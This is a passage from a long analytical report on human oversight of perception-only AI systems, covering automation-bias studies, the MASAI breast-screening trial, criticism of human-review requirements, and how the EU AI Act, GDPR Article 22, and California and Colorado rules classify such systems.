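Another remedy is to delay the output until the person has looked. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people searching simulated mammograms missed fewer targets overall, with no increase in false alarms, if they searched before seeing the computer's marks. When participants could choose whether to see the marks, few did. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a forced ten-second pause after the AI's recommendation improved decisions when users' trust was high. But AI Watchdog also cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias.

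Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment also answered before seeing the machine's answer, and many still abandoned correct answers. The photographs had disappeared by then, so they couldn't look again. Delaying the machine's answer may work better when people can return to the evidence, though this experiment didn't test that.

### Why missed cases get past the check

A person who reviews only a model's alerts can remove false alarms but can't recover anything the model missed, and may dismiss a few real alerts. Suppose a smoke detector catches 90% of fires, and a dispatcher who sees only its alerts confirms 95% of the real ones. Crews then go to 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of the fires. Even a perfect dispatcher couldn't raise this above 90%, because the other 10% of fires never produce an alert.

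If someone examines every image, the pipeline misses a fire only when both the model and the person miss it. With independent miss rates of 10% and 25%, they would both miss 2.5% of fires. In practice, they tend to miss the same cases. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that a second reader missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the first reader had also missed. The AI had flagged the other 13, but the second reader dismissed them. Most were small masses or subtle asymmetries.

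False alerts are easier to catch partly because an alert shows people where to look. A dispatcher can check the red box in seconds, but would have to search every photograph to find missed smoke. People also miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer. *The message matters* describes this "low prevalence" effect and cites an estimate that initial screening misses 20% to 40% of breast cancers. People focused on one task can also miss things they aren't looking for. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, 83% of 24 radiologists in one experiment missed an unexpected object in a scan.

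People also tend to discover false alarms sooner than misses. A crew that finds steam instead of smoke knows at once that the alert was false, but a cancer that screening missed may go undetected for two years.

People may also take a missing output as reassurance. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Patients could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition required its own treatment. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For another group, the software replaced the wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table shows how clinicians did on conditions where the AI's predictions were potentially harmful.

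| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated a condition the patient didn't have | Failed to treat a condition the patient had |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Deferral message | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a hidden prediction could be positive or negative, yet they treated the conditions whose predictions were hidden less often than clinicians working without AI. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had already used decision-support software and by 13 among those who had not. This suggests that experience or training could help, but the experienced group also contained more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

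When people can see the case, they don't seem to trust a wrong "no" from the model much more than a wrong "yes". Vicente and Matute found no significant difference between the two, and in Jabbour and colleagues' study, wrong predictions increased both kinds of error. The difference between a wrong "no" and a wrong "yes" is greatest when nobody opens a case without an alert.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that people and a perception model can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored every mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read those scoring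 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped radiologists locate suspicious findings.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. That is about 1,120 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000.

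Finding more cancers isn't enough to show that screening improved, because some might never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but it didn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

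Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without (sensitivity), a statistically significant difference. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups (specificity). Screening with AI also required far fewer readings.

Several features of the workflow probably contributed. A low score reduced the number of radiologists who read a mammogram, but at least one read every mammogram. In Norwegian data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45.0% of interval cancers. If radiologists had read only the top-scoring mammograms, they would have had no chance to find the other cancers.

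The software also directed the second reader to the cases most likely to need one. Suppose one mammogram in ten gets the top score, and that group contains 87% of the detectable cancers. If there are six such cancers per 1,000 women, about 5% of the mammograms in that group show one, compared with 0.6% overall. Cancer is then much more common among the cases that two people read, which may reduce the low prevalence effect. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that such sorting could subconsciously change how readily radiologists flag a case. If that happened in MASAI, it didn't increase false alarms.

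The response to a positive reading was also relatively mild. Screening programmes recall women for more tests before treating them, so a false alarm causes worry and inconvenience but doesn't lead straight to surgery. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports interim recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it.

The trial compared whole workflows, so it can't show how much each feature contributed. It also didn't measure how often radiologists accepted wrong suggestions, so automation bias could have been present but outweighed by the software's benefits. The result is good evidence for that workflow, but it comes from one product in one country's screening programme and is weak evidence for a gun detector whose reviewers see only the images it flags.

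In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it couldn't influence their first judgement. Any case above a set AI score went to a consensus discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement outperformed conventional reading. However, it saves less labour than MASAI's approach.

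### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring a human check can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they ask people to perform a kind of oversight that the evidence suggests people can't perform. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial tools. An agency can answer objections to an inaccurate model by saying that an official makes the final decision. If the model then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

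Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process.

People sometimes do catch a model's errors. Green discusses the best-known example, from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault made the county's software show some wrong risk scores, and staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. Those staff had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them. The example is evidence against the claim that human oversight never works, but it doesn't show how often oversight works elsewhere.

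Another reply is that critics compare human checks with perfection. Unaided officials also make mistakes, so a flawed tool with a flawed reviewer could still be an improvement. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) makes a related point against people who demand oversight. It argues that an AI system's unreliability doesn't by itself justify adding a human, because the human must improve the outcome. Hua and colleagues' participants did not improve it, since the system was more accurate without them. This reply still supports Green's demand for evidence, though it could sometimes lead to removing the reviewer.

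Defenders can also say that a human decision-maker is there for more than accuracy, because someone has to listen to a person's explanation and answer for the result. This is a good reason to keep an official involved in a benefit decision, but it doesn't make the official better at noticing a bad score. Accountability also requires some control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that responsibility can't be traced to a manager who neither understands the system nor can change it.

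Green's argument is persuasive against a blanket exemption for any model whose output a person reviews. It is much weaker against a workflow like MASAI's, though that workflow was tested as a whole, which is what Green asks for. A human check may justify lighter scrutiny of a model once someone has shown that the check works, but having a reviewer is not enough by itself.

### What a working check needs

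*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an account in which effective overseers need the power to affect the outcome, access to relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. The experiments and cases suggest more specific conditions.

The reviewer needs information the model didn't select or produce. A radiologist has the whole mammogram, and Allegheny's staff had the caller's account. In the arrest cases, evidence of where the suspect had been could provide such information, but a second look at the matched faces could not.

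Reviewers need time to look again after seeing the model's output. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often on a tight schedule and "have many cases to review", according to Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025). A reviewer who gets 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. Too many false alerts can therefore ruin an otherwise good check.

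If staff must write a justification to overrule the software but can accept its output with one click, they will probably accept it more often when tired. An agency can check for this by comparing how long each takes and looking at what happens to employees who wrongly overrule the software.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Reviewers can then learn how often the AI's result corrected the clinician and how often it led the clinician to abandon a correct answer. To find missed cases, the agency also has to follow up a sample of cases that produced no alert, or collect later outcomes, as MASAI did with interval cancers. Without these records, a human check can appear to work perfectly even if it fails to catch most of the cases the AI misses.

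When a reviewer correctly rejects an alert, the rejection must reach everyone who could act on the alert. At Kenwood High School, trained staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the principal overlooked the cancellation and police still came. A safer design would hold the alert until someone had reviewed it, or at least make the cancellation replace the original alert on every recipient's screen. Schools could test this with drills in which they send a false alert, cancel it and see who still responds.

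## Does the EU AI Act set its risk tiers by whether a system acts?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems into tiers by risk. It bans a few uses, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires openness about some others and leaves the rest largely alone. The tiers don't depend on whether a system acts, so a perception-only system can rank above one that acts. For example, software that only gives each job applicant a score is always high-risk, while an interview scheduler that arranges appointments and sends reminders can stay out of that tier.

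High-risk status brings much of the oversight that an exemption would remove. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must use suitable training and test data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and monitor the system after selling it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, also has duties.

The most detailed guide to the tiers is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission doesn't appear to have published one yet. Secure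 Privacy expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider who departs from it will need to document good reasons.

### Predictions count as outputs

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, including predictions, recommendations and decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". A smoke detector's "smoke, 85%" is a prediction, and it can influence the physical world even if the software doesn't send fire engines itself, because a dispatcher may send them in response.

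Not all software meets this definition. The few lines of ordinary code that combine a detector's boxes into one score would probably not be an AI system on their own, but would be part of one once joined to the detector. When it is unclear whether a bank runs one AI system or two, the European Commission expects authorities to examine the hardware, software, aims and interfaces case by case. A company therefore can't settle the matter by calling its recognition algorithm a neutral component, as Clearview did.

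### Bans on software that only perceives

Some perception-only systems fall in the strictest tier. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions. If an employer runs software that labels call-centre staff "irritated" from their voices, the ban applies even if no manager acts on the label.

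The ban exempts systems used for medical or safety reasons, but these are normally high-risk, as is emotion recognition in settings the ban doesn't cover. The ban also applies only to systems that use biometric data, which come from a person's body or behaviour. The European Commission counts the rhythm of someone's typing as biometric data, but not the words they type. The ban therefore covers software that infers an employee's mood from typing rhythm, but doesn't seem to cover software that infers it from the text of emails.

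The Act also bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, such as street cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist. The exceptions are searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. Outside these exceptions, the ban applies even if an officer checks each match before stopping anyone. Another ban covers software that deduces certain protected characteristics from biometric data. Software can fall under either ban even if it only outputs a label or match.

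### When detection is a safety function

A system can be high-risk because it affects the safety of a product. To qualify this way, it must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also require third-party conformity assessment, meaning one that involves an independent body. The Annex I laws cover many products, including lifts, toys, gas appliances and medical devices.

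A perception-only model can qualify by this route as a safety component. The European Commission's first example of a safety function is monitoring and detecting situations that may lead to physical harm, and another is detecting worn parts that need replacing. The Commission lists software that triggers an emergency stop as a separate example, so a component can serve a safety function without stopping anything. It also counts false negatives, false positives and misclassification as possible failures. Suppose a vision model in a lift detects hands between the doors and a separate controller stops the doors. If the model misses a hand, the controller won't stop the doors, so the model is a safety component even though it moves nothing.

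A system built for another purpose can qualify as a safety component if its failure would be dangerous. The Commission's example is software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. If a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion, the software is a safety component. Software that only adjusts heating times to a family's habits isn't, because a fault would leave the house cold or raise the bill.

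The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed this route when it amended the Act in July 2026. The old definition referred to a "safety function" without explaining the term. Now a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, automation, performance, user assistance or quality control don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. For example, camera software that counts passengers so that a lift can save electricity would normally fall outside the definition, but it would qualify if the lift also relied on the count to prevent overloading.

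The amendment also excludes products that need independent assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. This could affect wireless cameras. A gun detector added to ordinary school cameras has a safety purpose, but it may not be part of a product that needs an independent safety assessment, in which case this route wouldn't cover it. Machinery now follows a separate path, under which the Commission must write matching AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Medical devices, vehicles and aircraft also have their own rules.

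None of these changes creates an exemption for perception. They remove systems whose failures are harmless, whether or not the systems act.

### A list of purposes

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In employment, for example, the listed uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

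The risk tier depends on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. According to the European Commission, a provider can't avoid the high-risk tier by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising promotes them. A buyer who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. For instance, an employer that used a general text-matching tool to rank job applicants might have to document and test the tool as if the employer had built it.

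Because adding a human check doesn't change a system's purpose, the European Commission concludes in paragraph 70 that human involvement has no effect on whether a use is on the high-risk list. It treats human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status, not as a way to avoid it. Paragraph 71 gives human involvement one limited role, which is to help show that the system's own task is minor.

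The Commission says lie detectors used at borders are high-risk even if an official makes the final decision, because automation bias may lead the official to rely on them too much. This is close to Ben Green's view that having a reviewer isn't enough by itself.

Face matching shows how much a system's risk tier depends on its purpose. A company could sell the same encoder, with the same cosine similarity and threshold, to four customers.

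- A border agency uses it at an automated gate to check that a traveller matches the photograph in their passport. This is one-to-one verification, which the Act excludes from the high-risk biometric category.
- A stadium uses it at the entrance to detect people on a list of banned visitors. The Commission would also leave this out, because visitors actively step in front of the camera.
- A detective uses it to search a police database for a face from a security camera. This is high-risk, because the person takes no active part in being identified.
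- A police force uses it on live street cameras to look for anyone on a general watchlist. This is illegal unless one of the three exceptions applies.

The detective's system is in the higher tier even though it only provides a list of names, while the border gate may open automatically after a match. Here the tier depends mainly on what the match is for and whether the person being matched knowingly takes part, and hardly at all on whether a person or a machine acts on the result.

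### The filter and its four conditions

A provider whose system is on the Annex III list can still declare that it isn't high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group the applicant chose.
- It improves the result of work a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
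- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files or finding the relevant law.

All four are based on the idea that such systems don't materially influence decisions. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, a system has no material influence if it doesn't affect the substance of a decision, and therefore its result, whether a person or software makes the decision. Under this test, software can affect a decision it doesn't make.

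The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly. Under paragraph 93, a system that scores or ranks documents, or labels them "useful" or "less useful", is unlikely to be performing a narrow procedural task. Under paragraph 108, a system that evaluates a specific case or recommends an outcome isn't doing preparatory work, even if a person makes the decision. A system that gives an official the relevant legal provisions is doing preparatory work, unless it also tells the official that an applicant looks ineligible.

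For perception-only systems, this distinguishes between kinds of label. Labelling a file "passport scan" can be procedural, but labelling an applicant "looks unreliable" can't, even though both labels are classifier outputs and neither triggers an action.

A provider can never use the filter for a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may not involve a judgement or prediction about them. A CV scorer evaluates candidates using their personal data, so its provider can't use the filter even if the software has very little influence on hiring. The Commission also gives the example of software that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions, which could meet the third condition,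 but evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics too. Because it profiles the recruiters, it remains high-risk.

### Why a CV sorter can escape

The Commission's overview page gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk system, but its draft guidelines exempt software that recognises information in CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search. The two are consistent if "sorting" on the overview page means ranking candidates by merit, because software that only puts qualifications in one field and work history in another doesn't evaluate anyone.

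The assumption that such software can't affect who gets hired is less convincing, because a CV organiser can have a large effect on some candidates without ranking anyone. Suppose 1,000 applicants hold a required licence and the software fails to record it for 2% of them. A recruiter who searches the database for that licence will never see those 20 people, and nothing will prompt anyone to look for the error.

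A database search can also rank candidates. If the software embeds the recruiter's query and lists CVs by cosine similarity, the recruiter may never look at candidates near the bottom. The Commission classes software as high-risk if it searches for candidates and generates a shortlist, so a vendor that added this feature would probably lose the exemption.

### Who checks the exemption?

Providers decide for themselves whether the filter applies. Before selling the system, they must write down its purpose, the condition they rely on, their reasons and why the system doesn't profile people. National authorities can ask for this assessment and order corrections, and they can penalize a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

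Providers must also register exempted systems in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council kept this duty in the 2026 amendment, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. Providers still have to name the condition they rely on, though they no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons or list the member states where they offer the system.

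A job applicant could therefore find out that a vendor calls its CV software "procedural" but not why. Authorities can still get the full reasons, so the change doesn't prevent enforcement, but it makes it harder for researchers, journalists and buyers to spot a weak claim and report it.

### Systems sold in pieces

A company might try to avoid high-risk status by splitting its software into modules. Suppose one module extracts skills from CVs, a second compares them with a job description, and a third sorts the results. Each module's vendor could describe it as a procedural or preparatory tool.

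Paragraph 75 of the draft is meant to prevent this. The European Commission would treat the parts as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Under paragraph 90, a module that meets one of the four conditions by itself still loses the exemption if it is part of such a system. The three modules in the example rank candidates together, so the combined system is high-risk. The Commission extends this to agentic systems, in which several AI components coordinate their actions.

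Paragraph 76 preserves the exemption for parts of a system that are genuinely separable and don't contribute to outputs that materially influence a case. For example, a program that emails applicants acknowledging their application could remain exempt even when used alongside a high-risk system that scores them. Although the email program acts and the scoring system doesn't, the email doesn't affect who gets the job.

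This rule requires authorities to look at the pipeline, so it is probably the draft's most useful answer to the argument that a perception model is only a component. But it may leave the company that assembles the pipeline without the information it needs. Under the amended Act, when someone turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally help the new provider, including by disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not do this. A vendor could therefore withhold its test results from a customer that takes on responsibility for the whole system.

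### Guns, gunshots and raised arms

Classifying systems by purpose can also leave some out of the high-risk tier even when their alerts have serious consequences. In paragraph 372, the European Commission lists police tools that generally aren't high-risk under the law enforcement heading. They include detectors of weapons, suspicious parcels and gunshots, and software that flags running, raised arms or a posture that could mean someone is holding a weapon.

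The Commission explains in paragraph 371 that the listed uses mainly concern systems that are applied directly to people or can materially influence decisions. It reasons that a gunshot detector, for example, detects sounds and not people. But its alerts can still have consequences for people. A weapon alert is usually about whoever seems to be holding the weapon, as in the case of Taki Allen at Kenwood High School. An alert influences a decision if it determines where armed officers go and what they expect to find there. A system that detects raised arms is even harder to describe as detecting only objects.

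Other parts of Annex III contrast oddly with this exclusion. The annex lists software that monitors students for cheating in an exam, but generally not software that monitors the same students for guns. Police software that tracks a suspect between cameras is high-risk if it matches their face with a database. It isn't high-risk if it uses clothing colour and body outline, although that method may be more likely to confuse two people in similar coats.

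Some detectors could still be high-risk under a different heading, which covers systems that dispatch emergency services, including the police, or set priorities for them. For tools that warn of an emergency nobody has reported, the Commission would apply this heading only if the provider specifically intends the tool to decide when or where to send responders. A gunshot detector that marks a possible location for a dispatcher to consider would probably fall outside the heading, but it would probably be high-risk if its maker sold it for choosing where to send patrols.

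The Commission comes closest to a test based on action here, but it doesn't adopt one, because a tool that only recommends an action can still be high-risk. Its example of a high-risk wildfire tool predicts how a fire will develop and then either triggers the dispatch of crews or clearly recommends where to put them. California's smoke-detection software, which points out a plume and leaves the rest to staff, would probably not be high-risk if a European fire service used it in the same way.

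The EU AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it monitors queued emergency calls and alerts a human call-taker to life-threatening cases, even though the call-taker decides what to do. Software that monitors street noise and alerts a dispatcher to gunfire generally isn't high-risk. Both turn sound into an alert that a person must interpret, and someone could die if either system misses an emergency. The Act mentions emergency calls but not gunshots, which seems to explain the different classifications better than any difference in risk.

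### Large encoders

The high-risk tier applies to systems with a particular purpose, and a large encoder may have none until someone builds a product on it. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Providers of these models must, among other duties, give technical information to companies that build on them.

Under guidelines that the Commission published in 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. An image encoder can meet the first half of this criterion. A common estimate for transformers, the type of network behind most large models, is six operations for each parameter and each piece of training data. Suppose an encoder has 5 billion parameters and trains on 20 billion images, each cut into 256 patches:

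6 × 5 billion × 20 billion × 256 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ operations

This encoder exceeds the computing threshold, but it fails the second half of the criterion because it outputs only embeddings. It would still fail with a thousand times as much training. If a developer connects it to a language model that describes pictures, the combined model can generate language and may count as general-purpose, even though the encoder would make the same errors as before.

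The Commission's criterion is only indicative. The Act's definition covers models general enough to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and an encoder used for tumour detection, content moderation and face search arguably already does so. But a provider that follows the criterion will usually conclude that the general-purpose rules don't apply.

The consequences depend on how the provider releases the encoder. The amended Act requires a company that makes a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and components, covering the information and technical access the company needs to comply. Breaking this duty can now lead to a fine. The duty doesn't apply to suppliers who offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

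The developer of an openly released image encoder can therefore have neither the duties of a general-purpose model provider nor this duty to help customers. The maker of a high-risk product built on the encoder is still responsible for the product, but may be unable to find out which images the encoder learned from or which groups it confuses. Outsiders can test an openly released encoder, as researchers did with the pathology models, but tests can miss tampering that training records would reveal.

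### Eight systems compared

The table applies the Act and the Commission's draft to eight systems. None needs to take any action itself.

| System | Position under the Act | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| CV sorter that files details in a searchable database | On the Annex III list, but exempt through the filter | It organises information without evaluating candidates |
| CV scorer | High-risk | It evaluates candidates, and profiling rules out the filter |
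| Live face identification | Banned for police in public places, with three exceptions; otherwise high-risk | It identifies people who take no active part |
| One-to-one face verification | Not high-risk | It only confirms a claimed identity |
| Workplace emotion recognition | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons, when it is normally high-risk | It infers workers' emotions from biometric data |
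| Weapon detector | Generally not high-risk | It looks for objects, unless its purpose includes deciding where to send responders |
| Gunshot detector | Generally not high-risk | It listens for sounds, with the same proviso about responders |
| Large image encoder | No high-risk status by itself, and normally not a general-purpose model | It has no listed purpose and can't generate language, images or video |

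The two detectors could also become high-risk if used as safety components of a regulated product. The classifications of the CV sorter and the detectors depend heavily on the draft guidelines, so the final version or a court could change them.

### Later dates and systems already on sale

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The amendment delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components and regulated products. The bans on emotion recognition at work and live police face identification have applied since February 2025.

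The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management. A provider can comply without a standard, but it must then work out for itself how to show, for example, that a CV scorer is accurate enough.

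Many older systems will remain outside the rules after those dates. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

This avoids forcing companies to withdraw products their customers already depend on. But it could also discourage improvements. A provider that finds its CV scorer relies on a shortcut may hesitate to redesign the model if the new version has to meet rules that the faulty one doesn't.

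### Are the gaps justified?

The case for listing purposes is strongest when a provider has to classify its product before selling it, because the provider knows what it designed the product to do but not how every customer will respond to an alert. If the tier depended on the final action, the same weapon detector might be low-risk in a building where a guard checks a photograph and high-risk next door, where the alert goes straight to the police. A list is easier to apply and prevents providers from escaping the rules by adding a reviewer of doubtful value.

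There is also a reasonable case for leaving most object detectors out of the high-risk tier. The Commission wants that tier to cover only systems that pose a significant risk, and the European Parliament and Council found that the cost of compliance was already higher than expected. A rule that covered every detector would include software that counts empty train seats or searches a forest for a missing hiker. Object detectors don't have to identify anyone, so they usually threaten privacy less than face searches do. Other laws still apply to them, including data protection law on automated decisions.

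These arguments don't justify leaving a detector out of the high-risk tier when its alerts can bring armed police, since nearly all of those alerts may be false. Outside that tier, the AI Act doesn't require the provider to document the detector's false positive rate or monitor it after sale. Providers and deployers must still take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI, but under the amended Act they needn't guarantee any particular level.

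Testing for bias is also voluntary. The amendment allows providers of systems that aren't high-risk to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, but it doesn't require them to do so. A company could therefore lawfully choose not to check whether its weapon detector raises more false alerts about Black students.

A narrow addition to Annex III, such as systems intended to alert police or armed guards to a suspected weapon, could close this gap without covering every object detector. The European Commission must review the annex every year and can add uses that meet the Act's conditions, so this might not require a new law. Providers could still classify their products before selling them, because they know whether they are marketing a detector for that purpose.

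## What happens where a rule does turn on who takes the final step?

Unlike the EU AI Act, some rules depend on who or what makes the final decision. Data protection laws restrict decisions that software makes alone, and US military policy reserves its strictest review for weapons that attack targets without further human input. A perception-only model should easily fall outside such rules because it leaves the last step to someone else, though it is hard to say who decided if that person nearly always follows the model's score.

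### A score that counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

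Two companies could apparently avoid this rule if one calculates a score and an employee of the other reads it and refuses the customer. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, relied on this kind of division in the case that led to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

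The court held that the score itself was a decision, reading "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA had produced that probability by automated profiling, so the score met the "solely automated" condition whatever the bank's staff did afterwards. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score also had a significant effect.

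The court also warned of a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. The bank would have to give OQ that explanation but couldn't, because it generally doesn't have the information.

The ruling affects the model as well as the customer. Scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. A national law that authorises it must require appropriate statistical methods, steps to minimise errors and protection against discriminatory effects. These duties overlap with the oversight that an exemption would remove.

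However, the result depends on how clients use the score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. If a landlord treated the same score as a minor consideration, it might not count as a decision. A credit agency may therefore not know whether Article 22 applies until it learns how its clients use its scores. A close match between scores and clients' decisions doesn't prove reliance, since a careful loan officer and an accurate model would often reach the same answer independently.

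The court considered trade secrets again in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

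The European Commission has since proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change, although the final law could still differ from the draft.

### California's involved reviewer

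California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, took a narrower approach. An earlier draft covered technology that would "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", which could have included many scores that people merely consult. The final rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains that "substantially replace" means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

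Under the rules, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Accepting outputs without analysing them wouldn't meet these conditions.

The duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*. Littler, an employment law firm, lists the employment decisions covered as hiring, allocation of work, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. Employers must carry out a risk assessment before using covered technology for any of these decisions.

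Littler also warns that the required involvement may be impractical when AI ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. If 5,000 people apply and a proper review takes four minutes, reviewing everyone would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks for one recruiter. Accepting the duties that come with automated decisions might cost the employer less.

California's conditions are much better than requiring only a human signature. But they cover the reviewer's knowledge, work and authority, and don't require evidence that reviewers catch the model's errors. A trained recruiter can examine the whole application and still follow a wrong score because of automation bias. The employer would then have no duties under these rules for that decision, even though the model had changed the result.

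### Colorado's material influence

Colorado's trigger is closer to the reasoning in the SCHUFA case. In May 2026, the state replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person. The technology's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. Ranking, scoring, classifying and narrowing the options can count, while trivial or clerical uses don't. This standard resembles the test of material influence behind the AI Act's filter, but Colorado uses it to decide which systems the law covers at all.

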